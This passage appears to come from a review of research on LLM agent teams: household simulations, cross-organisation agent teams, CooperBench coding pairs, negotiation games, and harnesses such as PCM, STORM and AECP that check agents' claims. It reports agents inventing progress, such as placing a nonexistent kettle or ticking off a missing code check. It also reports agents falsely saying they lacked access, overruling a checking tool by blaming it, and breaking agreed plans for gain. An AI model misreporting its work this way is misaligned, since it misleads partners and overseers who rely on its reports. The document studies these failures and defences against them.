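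In Hidden Profile with a limit of 15 words per message, the same instructions cut the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 from 100% to 0%. Every accuracy figure in this task is a multiple of one third, which is what a single session with three agents would produce, so each result may come from very few runs. In the logs, some agents took the advice as a reason to be polite and agreed before sharing the facts that only they knew, which may explain the drop.

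Communication could make much of this reasoning unnecessary. The agents in the two-option game can't talk to each other. If they could, one honest message about the next move would remove the need to guess it, as in the box task.

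## False messages and unchecked claims

An agent can send a false message without meaning to deceive anyone. B might tell A that the blue box is in the kitchen because that seems a likely place, without having looked. If the box is elsewhere and A believes B and walks to the kitchen, the team is worse off than if B had said nothing. Lin and colleagues use the term "communication hallucinations" for messages that seem useful but are inaccurate, misleading or made up.

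Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured this problem in detail in the household simulation described earlier. In their May 2026 study, they added a dialogue channel to PARTNR, a benchmark of household chores, and compared agents with and without it.

### Two agents in one house

A robot and a humanoid are told, for example, to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. Both agents can carry objects, but only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on. They start in different rooms.

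Each agent keeps a world graph, a tree of what it has seen: the house contains rooms, the rooms contain furniture, and the furniture holds objects. The graph grows as the agent explores, and neither agent can read the other's. An agent that needs an object from a room it hasn't explored has to search for it or rely on its partner.

The researchers tested two kinds of dialogue. With costed messaging, an agent that sends a message gives up its physical action for that turn. With free messaging, every reply contains an action and can also include a message, and the partner's messages arrive automatically. One version of each kind encouraged the agents to talk more.

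The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers repeated some of them with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. All three date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

### Measuring conflict and shared beliefs

The conflict rate, introduced earlier, can be written as

conflict rate = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ₜ,

where *n* is the number of joint planning steps and *c*ₜ is 1 if the agents' actions and targets at step *t* are identical, and 0 otherwise. If one agent puts a lamp on a table and the other takes it away again, that doesn't count as a conflict.

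To measure shared beliefs, let *V*ᵢ be the set of things agent *i* has observed. Its belief set *B*ᵢ contains *V*ᵢ and everything that its partner has mentioned to it. Observation convergence (OC) and belief convergence (BC) are the overlaps of these sets:

OC = |*V*₀ ∩ *V*₁| / |*V*₀ ∪ *V*₁|,

BC = |*B*₀ ∩ *B*₁| / |*B*₀ ∪ *B*₁|.

BC and OC are each the number of things in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The alignment gap, BC − OC, is meant to measure what dialogue adds to exploration.

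Suppose agent 0 has seen *a*, *b* and *c*, and agent 1 has seen *c* and *d*. They have one thing in common out of four, so OC is 0.25. Agent 0 now sends some messages:

| What agent 0 mentions | What agent 1 then believes in | Belief overlap | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *c*, *d* | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 |
| *a* | *a*, *c*, *d* | 2/4 = 0.50 | +0.25 |
| *a* and five invented objects | *a*, *c*, *d* and the five inventions | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 | −0.03 |

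One true message doubles the overlap, and five inventions more than cancel the gain.

The last figure depends on a questionable convention. A mention is added only to the receiver's belief set, as if agent 0 didn't believe its own message. If agent 0 does believe in the five objects, the two agents share seven beliefs out of nine, an overlap of 0.78, though five of those seven are about objects that don't exist. A negative alignment gap therefore indicates ungrounded messages, but not necessarily disagreement between the agents.

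Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also calculate a grounded gap, which ignores mentions of anything that neither agent has observed. In the example, it stays at +0.25 whatever agent 0 invents.

### Less conflict, fewer completed tasks

A run succeeds if the agents complete every subgoal and respect any required order. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Condition | Success rate | Subgoals completed | Conflict rate | Messages per run |
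|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Costed messages | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| Costed, more talk encouraged | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.000 | 4.2 |
| Free messages | 0.412 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 13.4 |
| Free, more talk encouraged | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 19.2 |

Costed dialogue almost eliminated conflict, but success fell by about 18 percentage points. Lost time can't be the main reason, because success was lower still when messages were free. The time budget was also generous, at 10,000 simulator steps. (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give 2,000 on a conference poster, but one run in the paper lasted 6,869.)

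The size of the drop is less certain than it appears from the table. The researchers say the table covers 80 episodes, but no whole number of successes out of 80 gives a rate of 0.706 or 0.529. All five success rates fit 51 episodes, in which case costed dialogue reduced successes from 36 to 27.

With costed messages, Haiku's success rate fell by 37 points and its conflict rate by 60. Mistral Large's rates fell by 5 and 41 points. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report that the drop in success is statistically significant for every model, with *p* below 0.01. This seems impossible for Mistral Large, because five points over 80 episodes is a net loss of only four successes. Even if only four outcomes changed, all for the worse, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in eight.

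The silent agents chose identical actions 94% of the time and still succeeded in 71% of runs. Duplication may explain part of this result, although the researchers didn't test this. If two agents both go to fetch the same lamp, they waste time, but the lamp still arrives if one of them fails. When agents divide the work, each subgoal depends on one agent and on the truth of its reports.

### What the agents talked about

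A program searched the messages for the simulator's names for objects, furniture and rooms, then checked which agent had seen each one.

| Who had seen the thing mentioned | Costed messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| Only the sender | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
| Only the receiver | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither agent | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |

Across the dialogue conditions, 60% to 69% of mentions referred to things that neither agent had observed. About one in ten referred to something the sender alone had seen, and only these mentions could pass on a new observation.

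In one run with free messages, the agents had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then to a chair in the dining room. At the first step, the robot said that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid correctly reported that it couldn't find one, but at the next step it confirmed that the kettle was in place. When the robot admitted that it hadn't found the kettle either, the humanoid corrected it. The agents skipped the lamp and the backpack. The humanoid finally reported placing a kettle on the chair, although it had no kettle. The talking agents completed none of the subgoals in this episode, while silent agents had completed 83% of them.

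The program counts both inventions and forecasts in the "neither" row. If the task is to move a lamp, an agent that says "I'll look for the lamp" is mentioning something neither agent has seen, but the message isn't false.

The program also seems to classify some real objects as things neither agent had seen. In the pineapple episode, the robot told the humanoid which counter the pineapple was on and how to place the food beside it. The team completed the whole task, compared with a third of the subgoals when the agents were silent. Yet the program put three of the seven mentions in the robot's two status messages in this category. It checks each mention against the last saved copy of the agents' graphs, so it may miss what an agent has only just seen.

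The program also misses ordinary phrases such as "the lamp". Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had a language model search 60 messages for these phrases. The model found 206 mentions, while the program found 63, and it placed 82% of the 206 in the "neither" category. This suggests that the original share is too low, but ordinary phrases taken from the task instruction are also the most likely to be forecasts.

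Another measure shows how well agents choose what to tell their partner. It is the share of things mentioned that are new to the receiver, minus the share of things the sender has seen that are new to the receiver. An agent that picks topics at random would score about zero. The agents scored −0.085 with costed messages and −0.232 with free ones, so they favoured things their partner already knew. Mentioning known things is reasonable when agreeing on a plan, since both agents need to know what the plan refers to. But agents with free messages often repeated almost the same status report, which did not help either agent.

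### Whether false messages caused the failures

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that success was lower because ungrounded mentions cancel the benefit of true ones. With costed messages, the alignment gap was −0.15, while the grounded gap was +0.19. True messages did give these agents shared knowledge beyond what they had explored in common.

True messages didn't fully make up for the talking agents having seen less in common than the silent agents. Silent agents ended with an overlap of 0.92, so both had seen nearly everything that either had seen. With costed messages, observation overlap was 0.67, and adding the grounded gap raised it only to 0.86. The corresponding figures in the other dialogue conditions range from 0.71 to 0.89. Seeing less in common can be efficient, but it leaves each agent more dependent on its partner's reports.

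False messages may have caused some failures more directly. In the logs of several runs, one agent claimed that a phase was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped working. Silent agents in the same episodes continued and finished the remaining subgoals. The researchers don't say how many of the lost successes ended this way, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Claims that nobody checks

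In the house, an agent that doubted a report could go and check. Checking is harder when agents work for different departments or companies. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, published in October 2026, covers more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own documents, tools and credentials and could reach the others only through messages. The agents ran recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

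The agents had compatible goals in 374 of the 488 scenarios. In most of these, a lead agent had to write a legal document, update a customer record or answer a question with help from specialists. In the rest of the 488, the agents' interests were partly or wholly opposed, which raises the separate problem of deliberate deception.

The researchers sorted the failures into 20 modes in four categories. Discovery and delegation covers finding a suitable partner and giving it the right work. Conduct and fidelity covers agents that break rules or act against the people they represent. The other two, grounding and verification, concern false or unchecked information:

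| Category | Mode | Example in the box task |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Misdirected request | A asks B about A's own room, which B has never seen |
| Grounding | Filing with a request outstanding | A submits the final report before B has answered |
| Grounding | Confident false missing | A reports that there is no blue box without asking B, who has it |
| Grounding | Inconsistent records | A records two deliveries and B records one |
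| Grounding | Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace a delivery to the request that authorized it |
| Verification | No re-check | A reports an empty shelf, and B could look but doesn't |
| Verification | Filing on unchecked corroboration | B cites A's report as proof that the shelf is empty |
| Verification | Detection without consequence | B sees that A's report is wrong and follows it anyway |
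| Verification | Undrawn conclusion | B's notes contradict A's report, but B doesn't put the two together |

In one legal scenario, the lead agent listed an expert report and a sales spreadsheet as "not reviewed because not provided". Two specialists in its directory had these files, but it had contacted neither. In another, the lead made the same mistake about extracts from a zoning law that its only partner had.

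These documents scored 0.75 and 0.91 out of 1. The rubric gives credit for each criterion a document meets, so a lead can submit a document that includes a false statement about what the team has and still score well.

No agent in any run opened a source or queried a system again to check a partner's factual claim. This affected a team that had to find the winner of the 2026 football World Cup, where only one member could reach the web. That agent's built-in browsing tool refused two requests, so it told its partner that it had no access, without trying an ordinary shell command. The team scored zero. A different agent in the same position found the answer with such a command.

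This zero is hard to interpret because the researchers don't say in how many runs a check was possible. An agent often can't check a claim, because the documents belong to its partner or only the partner can browse. In one run where every agent had web access, the coordinator submitted its answer with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them. The quotations were genuine, so the missing check did no harm here.

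Agents can also question a claim without looking anything up. One analyst presented text as exact quotations when a model had generated it from search results, and gave an address that wasn't in the search output. When its partner objected, it withdrew the claim. The researchers found failures largely through automated tagging and acknowledge that it may have missed some. They make claims only about which failures occur, not how often.

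They conclude that a team is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless something in the system checks the members' claims. This goes further than their evidence, since a false claim can be irrelevant to the task, or another partner may supply the right information.

### What environment logs add

For each run, the researchers recorded what happened in the environment (tool calls, their results and changes to files or databases), graded the final product, and judged what the agents wrote to each other. Many of the false claims can't be identified from the messages alone.

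A reader can't tell from the message "I have no web access" whether it is true. The log shows two refused requests and no attempt to use the shell. Similarly, "not provided" may honestly describe a missing file. To know that it is false, someone has to see which agent had the file and whether the lead asked for it.

Readers of the logs can also find true messages that had no effect. In one customer-service scenario, a coordinator asked a legal specialist whether a discount had been approved. The specialist sent a record with the exact conditions, such as a 12-month limit on price protection. The two agents seem to have communicated well in these messages, but the coordinator never forwarded the record to the agent that kept the customer database, so the final entry lacked the evidence and the conditions.

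An incomplete log can make a true report look like a fabrication, so the researchers checked by hand every case in which a program found no action to support an agent's claim. Even a complete log doesn't show why an agent acted as it did, though the agent's written reasoning sometimes does. For example, one lead agent that contacted nobody wrote that the specialists had no role in its document.

### Pooling divided information

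Even when every message is true, a team can fail to combine what its members know. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, a benchmark from July 2026, tested this with 180 tasks whose best solution a program can calculate. There are 60 in each of three settings:

- In the numerical menu setting, two agents choose dishes for two guests. Each sees part of the ingredient stock and one guest's scores for every dish.
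- The descriptive menu setting replaces the scores with incomplete descriptions of both guests, such as their allergies and favourite cuisines.
- In task allocation, a leader and two workers divide ten tasks. Each knows its own resources and efficiency, and sees a fragment of a shared budget.

The agents, all copies of the same model, could talk for up to six rounds. Their score was the value of their decision as a percentage of the best possible value. A decision that broke a constraint, such as a menu that needed more eggs than were available, scored zero.

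The researchers also gave all the information to a single agent, which decided without discussion. For task allocation, they added a version in which the whole team received all the information and still discussed it. The table gives average scores for runs without mathematical tools.

| Model | Numerical menu: team | Numerical menu: one informed agent | Allocation: team | Allocation: one informed agent | Allocation: fully informed team |
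|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 | 94.6 | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini planned numerical menus well when it had all the information. When two copies each had part of it, only 13% of their menus were valid. The stronger models handled this setting, but GPT-5.1 dropped from 90.7 to 56.0 when it had to pool descriptions of the guests.

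The two kinds of team in task allocation offer the most informative comparison, because both discuss their decision. Dividing the information lowered the score by 15 points for GPT-5.1, 34 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 19 for GLM-4.7 and 5 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Discussion itself seems to help, since fully informed teams did better than single agents with the same information, although the teams also had more attempts and wrote more text. In one example, a single agent calculated that a plan needed seven units of a worker's time when only six were available, then submitted it anyway. In the team version, the worker rejected proposals that exceeded its limits. Agents can check a partner's proposal when they have the relevant facts themselves.

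The shared budget caused a different problem. In one task, the agents saw 63, 74 and 204 units of ingredients. Their instructions were to add these amounts, which total 341. A solver (a program that computes the best allocation from the agents' estimates) proposed a plan that fitted this total, but two agents mistook their own fragments for the whole budget and called the plan infeasible. The leader saw the larger fragment but gave in to their concern, and the team ended without a valid allocation.

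Wang and colleagues call this the "skepticism trap". The agents rejected something true, the reverse of what happened in the kettle episode. Telling agents to be more suspicious could make such errors more common.

Without the solver, the team treated the smallest fragment, 63, as the limit and agreed on a small, safe plan. Because such a plan counts as valid, a team can have a high share of valid decisions even when it completely fails to pool information.

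In task allocation, GPT-5.1 agents usually got a good plan from the solver. Its last proposals averaged 96.7, which suggests that the agents' estimates were mostly adequate. But the agents' final decisions scored 76.1 and never exactly matched the solver's plan, so much of the loss in this condition came after they had pooled their information.

Wrong beliefs also did less harm than one might expect. In the numerical menu setting, GPT-5.1 overestimated 36% of the available quantities on average but still scored above 90 in every version. Overestimating the flour, for example, doesn't matter if no chosen dish needs more than is available. Across models, such overestimates accounted for about 8% of the variation in how far teams fell behind a single informed agent.

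These scores may understate what current models can do. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and used one fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

### Which checks help

A simple safeguard is to attach provenance to each claim: a record of where it came from and what supports it. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims along a chain of five agents, each of which summarized the claim for the next. The final summary kept the original meaning in 63% of cases when the agents received only text, and in 97% when each claim came with its support status, source, evidence and history. The share of unsupported added details fell from 31% to 2%. These figures come from chains in which every agent was a copy of the same small open-weight model.

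The agents returned the claim and its provenance record in a fixed format, which may itself have encouraged them to copy the claim. Cao and Dou did not test the format without the provenance, so the effect of each is unclear. Their method also preserves false claims as faithfully as true ones. A team could use it to keep "the robot saw a kettle" distinct from "the robot expects a kettle".

A stricter approach compares claims with logs automatically. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a system in which a separate service records an agent's tool calls and approvals in a log that the agent can't alter. When the agent claims that a test passed, it attaches the relevant log entries, and the receiver's software marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven.

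Of 712 false messages, the system rejected 626, passed on 76 marked as unproven, and accepted 10. In all ten, the sender cited a test that had passed earlier but began to fail after someone changed the code. The evidence was genuine but out of date, and the method can prove only that something happened, not that it is still true. It also depends on a trustworthy logging service. A log of past actions can't guarantee that an agent will keep a promise, a problem that recurs when agents edit the same code. Ghosh designed both the system and the benchmark, so independent tests would be useful.

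A check also doesn't help if the agents overrule it. In one of the cooperative puzzles in *PARLEY* (2026), two agents have to make their grids match. In an example from the paper, a checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly, blamed the reported difference on an error in the tool, and ended the task.

A harness that blocks the run until the check succeeds is safer. In a software scenario from the October study, the rules required an agent to compare a partner's model file with a reference before releasing it. The first version failed the comparison, and the agent approved the release only after a later version matched exactly. The feedback that made the Sokoban agents recheck the board was similar, but it let the run continue if they still disagreed.

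None of these experiments shows that checking messages makes a team more successful at its task. Cao and Dou measured whether claims kept their meaning, and Ghosh measured whether false ones got through. The household simulation would be a good place to test this, because the simulator already records what each agent has seen. A program could compare every message with the sender's world graph and block or label claims about things that aren't in it. If ungrounded claims caused the failures, the success rate should recover. The program would have to allow "I'll look for the lamp" but catch "the lamp is on the sofa", so searching for object names wouldn't be enough.

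## Broken commitments and conflicting changes to shared work

People who write software together rely on each other's promises about changes they haven't made yet. If one programmer renames a function while another writes code that calls it by its old name, each version works separately but the combined code fails.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) measures how well language-model agents handle broken commitments and conflicting changes to shared work. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust.

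### Two features and one merge

In each task, two agents get the same code and each is assigned a different feature to add. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features to make sure the features were compatible. But in 77.3% of tasks, the separate reference solutions conflict because they change the same part of the code.

A run goes as follows:

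1. Each agent gets a description of its own feature and a private copy of the code. It can't see its partner's feature or files.
2. The agents work at the same time, with up to 100 actions each. Either can send a free-text message at any moment, and the harness adds it to the partner's next prompt.
3. The harness merges the two sets of changes with Git, the standard version-control program. If this doesn't give working code, it tries keeping both agents' lines wherever they clash, and then calls a small model that resolves trivial conflicts.
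4. The harness runs the tests for both features on the merged code. The team succeeds only if all of them pass.

In the solo condition, one agent implements both features. The table shows success rates calculated from the published counts.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Team successes as a share of solo successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 55% |
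| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 73% |

Khatua and colleagues round the results for GPT-5 and Claude teams to about 25% and call the loss the "curse of coordination". They report an average drop of 30% across models, but based on the counts, successes over all five models fell by 46%. The drop was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

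In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each extra agent probably brought another feature, which would lower the success rate even if coordination didn't get worse.

### Fewer conflicts, no more successes

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. For most models, this reduced the number of merge conflicts, but it made no significant difference to success. The success rates at two points in the merging procedure help to explain why:

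| Model | Ordinary Git merge: silent | Ordinary Git merge: messages | All merge methods: silent | All merge methods: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.9% | 6.7% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by more than six percentage points. The gain disappeared once the harness could repair conflicts by other means, because the repairs helped teams that didn't exchange messages more than teams that did. Messages therefore helped the two strongest models, but a better merge tool could provide most of the same benefit.

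Agents avoided conflicts more often when they planned early and were specific. When one of them sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Runs without conflicts averaged 32.6 references to line numbers, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. These are correlations, and agents that plan early may be better in other ways.

Agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't ensure that the code works. In one task, two agents extended a function in the Jinja2 library that groups a list by an attribute, such as users by city. One had to add a case-sensitivity option that was off by default, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about where to edit. The first agent mentioned the correct default. The second later reported that it had added both options, with case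 sensitivity on by default, and neither noticed the contradiction. Khatua and colleagues describe this as successful spatial coordination without semantic coordination.

### Symptoms and causes

The researchers sorted failed runs by their visible symptoms. GPT-5 did the labelling, and human experts agreed with it in 48 of 50 cases.

| Symptom | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work overlap | Both agents write the same thing | B rewrites A's code despite a warning, and the merge keeps B's faulty version |
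| Divergent architecture | Design choices clash even though the text merges | B restructures a class, and functions that A added there vanish |
| Repetition | An agent resends information | A reports the same finished edit twice |
| Unresponsiveness | A question gets no answer | A asks which approach B prefers, and B never replies |
| Unverifiable claims | An agent reports a change that its partner can't check | A says that a setting is in place, but it is missing after the merge |
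| Broken commitment | A promised change is absent | A promises two parameters, confirms both and delivers one |
| Dependency access | Nobody warns how modules depend on each other | Two modules import each other, and the program crashes on starting |
| Placeholder misuse | An agent ignores an agreed insertion point | B puts its code somewhere other than at A's marker |
| Parameter flow | An agent relies on an outdated interface | A makes a function accept several files, and B's code still expects one |
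| Timing dependency | An agreed order doesn't survive the merge | Both plan to fix a photo's orientation before cropping it, but the merged code only crops |

Repetition accounted for 14.7% of the labels. It is the least harmful item on the list, since a redundant message wastes a step but doesn't break any code.

Khatua and colleagues then read 50 failed runs themselves and gave each one an underlying cause:

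| Cause | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent knows its partner's plan but acts as if the partner weren't carrying it out | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent doesn't do what it promised, or promises something the partner can't verify | 32% |
| Communication | The agents fail to exchange information or settle a question | 26% |

In the example of an expectation failure, agent A announced that it would edit a file and call a function that agent B was writing. B said exactly where it would insert its own code. Both had the information they needed, but A wrote its part as if B's code wouldn't be there, and the merge failed. Partner-modelling methods try to prevent this kind of error.

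In the commitment example, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else in a function. It later reported the work as done, with a tick mark. The check was missing from the merged code, and the partner had relied on the claim because it had no way to verify it.

In the communication failure, A asked B which of two approaches it preferred, to avoid losing functionality while resolving a conflict. B didn't answer, and both agents continued on assumptions that might not match.

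With only 50 runs, the ranking is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 56% for expectation failures and 16% to 40% for communication failures. The table also lists a coordination cause for every failure, but GPT-5 failed 337 of these tasks when working alone, compared with 469 when working in teams, so coding difficulties could account for most of the teams' failures.

In the version of the study for the October 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, Khatua and colleagues used a better measure, the failure rate on tasks where each agent could implement its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half of these tasks when working together. Some of these failures may be ordinary coding errors, since an agent that solved a feature once might fail it on a second attempt, but such errors seem unlikely to explain a rate near one half.

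### Newer models

The best later comparison uses Claude Opus 4.6. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, report results for 47 CooperBench tasks, all with this model:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 26 of 47 |
| Two agents, standard CooperBench set-up | 13 of 47 |
| Two agents with Relic | 28 of 47 |

Opus 4.6 teams in the standard set-up completed half as many tasks as a single agent, a gap no smaller than for GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 teams. This suggests that newer models alone haven't closed the gap. Teams using Relic, a harness that turns recurring problems into enforced rules, closed it. They completed two more tasks than the single agent, but that lead is too small to show that two agents are better than one.

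Scores on the full benchmark have risen a lot. Du and colleagues list a team of two equal agents with access to Git at 59.1%, a team with a fixed leader at 74.4%, and Relic at 79.1%. They excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If these tasks were impossible for everyone, the original success rates were too low, but the ratio between teams and single agents would stay the same. The higher scores don't show how large the gap between teams and single agents is, because Du and colleagues give no solo score on the full set.

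### The models or the harness

The solo agent in CooperBench has two advantages over the paired agents. It doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, and it can see both feature descriptions and run the combined code before it finishes. The paired agents never see the merged product. Testing a team in a shared workspace would separate the effects of these two advantages, but the January study didn't test such a team.

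Khatua and colleagues suggest that training models to distrust claims they can't check conflicts with having them work on separate copies of the code, where they have to rely on such claims from their partners. This is a hypothesis, and the household agents in the previous section showed no sign of distrust when they confirmed their partner's false reports.

The October version reports that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. This is the strongest evidence that the models are at fault, because it shows that isolation doesn't make the tasks impossible.

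On the other hand, Relic more than doubled the number of completed tasks without changing the model. Current agents probably need a harness to enforce what human pairs manage by talking. A developer can fix the harness today, but the model's weakness still matters if the aim is an agent that can join any team, including a team of people.

### Agreeing on a plan and carrying it out

*When Plans Collide*, a negotiation study from 2026, uses Bratman's account of shared intention to divide joint planning into three stages. Agents first learn what they need to know about each other, then agree on a plan, then carry it out. The study found that agents failed at every stage. They disclosed too little, settled on proposals made without enough information, and abandoned plans they had agreed on.

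*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) gives detailed figures for a game with the same design. Two agents buy from a common supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each has private projects that turn certain combinations of resources into points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then they choose their purchases separately. If together they ask for more of any resource than exists, both score zero. Suppose there are ten stones and the agents agree to take six and four. If the first then asks for eight and the second still asks for four, both score zero.

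Each game had four rounds, and the study covered 2,880 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The researchers kept only scenarios for which each model had found the best solution when working alone with full information. When the agents' interests conflicted most, exchanging messages raised the average team reward from 18% to 63% of the maximum, but pairs still found the best joint plan in only a third of these rounds.

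To see how much of the shortfall came from missing information, the researchers told both agents in one pair, GPT-5 mini and Qwen, everything about each other's projects before the conversation.

| Measure | Private projects | Projects revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, share of maximum | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Best joint plan reached | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Requests exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
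| Agents misunderstood each other | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Same poor allocation repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Agreement abandoned | 14.8% | 13.8% |

With full information, the pair recovered 5.7 of the 20.4 points it had been losing, or about 28%. The rest of the loss came from the later stages. The agents understood each other almost perfectly but didn't choose better plans, and they broke agreements about as often as before. They were also twice as likely to stick with an allocation they could have improved.

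A language model judged whether the agents had misunderstood each other or abandoned an agreement. For most labels, its judgments matched those of human annotators only moderately (kappa of about 0.4 or higher), so the rates are approximate.

Some agents seemed to forget what they had agreed. In their private reasoning, they worked out a new allocation without mentioning their own earlier proposal. Others proposed a plan, got their partner's consent, and then switched to a purchase that would earn them more. Yao and colleagues treat both as failures to connect words to later actions. The second could also be selfishness, since the agents had their own projects, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't separated the two explanations. In CooperBench, the agents had nothing to gain from breaking a promise.

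### Rejecting writes based on old information

One way to reduce such failures is to put agents in the same workspace and have the harness check every change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, do this with a system called STORM. It keeps a version number for every file, which goes up by one each time an agent changes the file. It also records which version of each file an agent last read. Let *S* be this record for one agent. The agent may write only if

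*v*(*g*) = *v*_now(*g*) for every file *g* in *S*,

where *v*(*g*) is the version that the agent read and *v*_now(*g*) is the current one. The rule covers every file the agent has read, not just the one it wants to change.

Suppose an online shop's code has two files. The file *tax* contains a function that returns the tax rate as 0.2, and *invoice* calculates what a customer owes. Both files are at version 1, and agent B has read them.

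1. A changes the function to return 20, meaning 20 percent. *Tax* is now at version 2.
2. B, still expecting 0.2, writes in *invoice* that the total is the price times one plus the rate.
3. If the agents work on separate copies, Git merges the changes without complaint, because they are in different files. A customer who buys something for $100 now owes $2,100 instead of $120.
4. Under STORM, the harness compares versions before accepting B's change. *Invoice* is current, but B read version 1 of *tax*, so the harness rejects the write and names the outdated file.
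5. B reads *tax* again, divides the rate by 100 and resubmits. The harness accepts the change.

If the target file itself has changed, the harness also sends the file's new content and a list of the differences. A rejected agent gets a short reservation on the file so that two agents can't keep blocking each other. Agents leave comments explaining what their code is for, and a manager agent divides the work, runs the tests and commits the result.

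If B writes *invoice* before A changes *tax*, both writes are valid. A hasn't read *invoice*, so nothing it relied on is out of date, and the customer still owes $2,100. STORM protects an agent from acting on old information but doesn't warn it when a later change breaks its finished work, though a test might catch the error.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, in which agents fill in the missing code of 16 software libraries. The table gives the share of all tests passed and the average of the libraries' individual shares. "Separate copies" means that agents worked in isolation and merged their changes at the end.

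| Model | All tests: one agent | All tests: separate copies | All tests: STORM | Per library: one agent | Per library: separate copies | Per library: STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 24.6% | 46.2% | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 34.0% | 16.7% | 61.4% | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.8% | 18.5% | 32.3% | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate copies in every comparison. It also passed more tests overall than a single agent because it did better on a few very large libraries, but with Qwen and DeepSeek the single agent had the higher average per library. On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce research papers, STORM with Sonnet scored 74.1, compared with 72.7 for separate copies and 68.7 for a single agent.

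To achieve these gains, the Sonnet team spent $292 and about 13 hours on Commit0-Lite, compared with about $66 and 6.5 hours for the single agent and about $212 and 9 hours for separate copies. The figures for the single agent and separate copies are estimates based on the published costs and times per point. The single agent had 100 steps, while each of up to four workers had 80 and the manager had 50, so part of STORM's lead may come from doing more work. A fairer test would give the single agent the same budget.

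Agents that were simply told to stay within their own files passed 24.0% of all tests, no better than agents with separate copies. This suggests that instructions alone don't account for STORM's advantage. When Liu and colleagues raised the maximum number of workers from two to eight, Sonnet's share of tests passed rose from 38.2% to 69.7%, while the cost rose from $199 to $429.

### Turning promises into contracts

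STORM knows which files an agent has read but not what anyone has promised. The Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, or AECP, makes the promise itself something that the harness can check. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, replace free messages between agents with structured records. Some record useful discoveries about the code, and the harness shows them to an agent when it opens the part they concern. Others, called contract artifacts, record what one module promises to provide to the rest. They work like this:

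1. A leader agent divides the program into modules and assigns each to a worker.
2. Before writing a module, its worker declares the names of its functions, how to call them and what they return.
3. The harness creates a stub, an empty module with the declared functions. Other workers can start writing code that uses it, and they register which functions they depend on.
4. When the worker submits the finished module, the harness compares it with the contract without running the code. If a promised function is missing or takes the wrong arguments, it rejects the submission and reports the mismatch.
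5. If the worker changes the contract, the harness marks everyone who depends on the changed part as out of date. They can't finish until they have read the new version and registered again.

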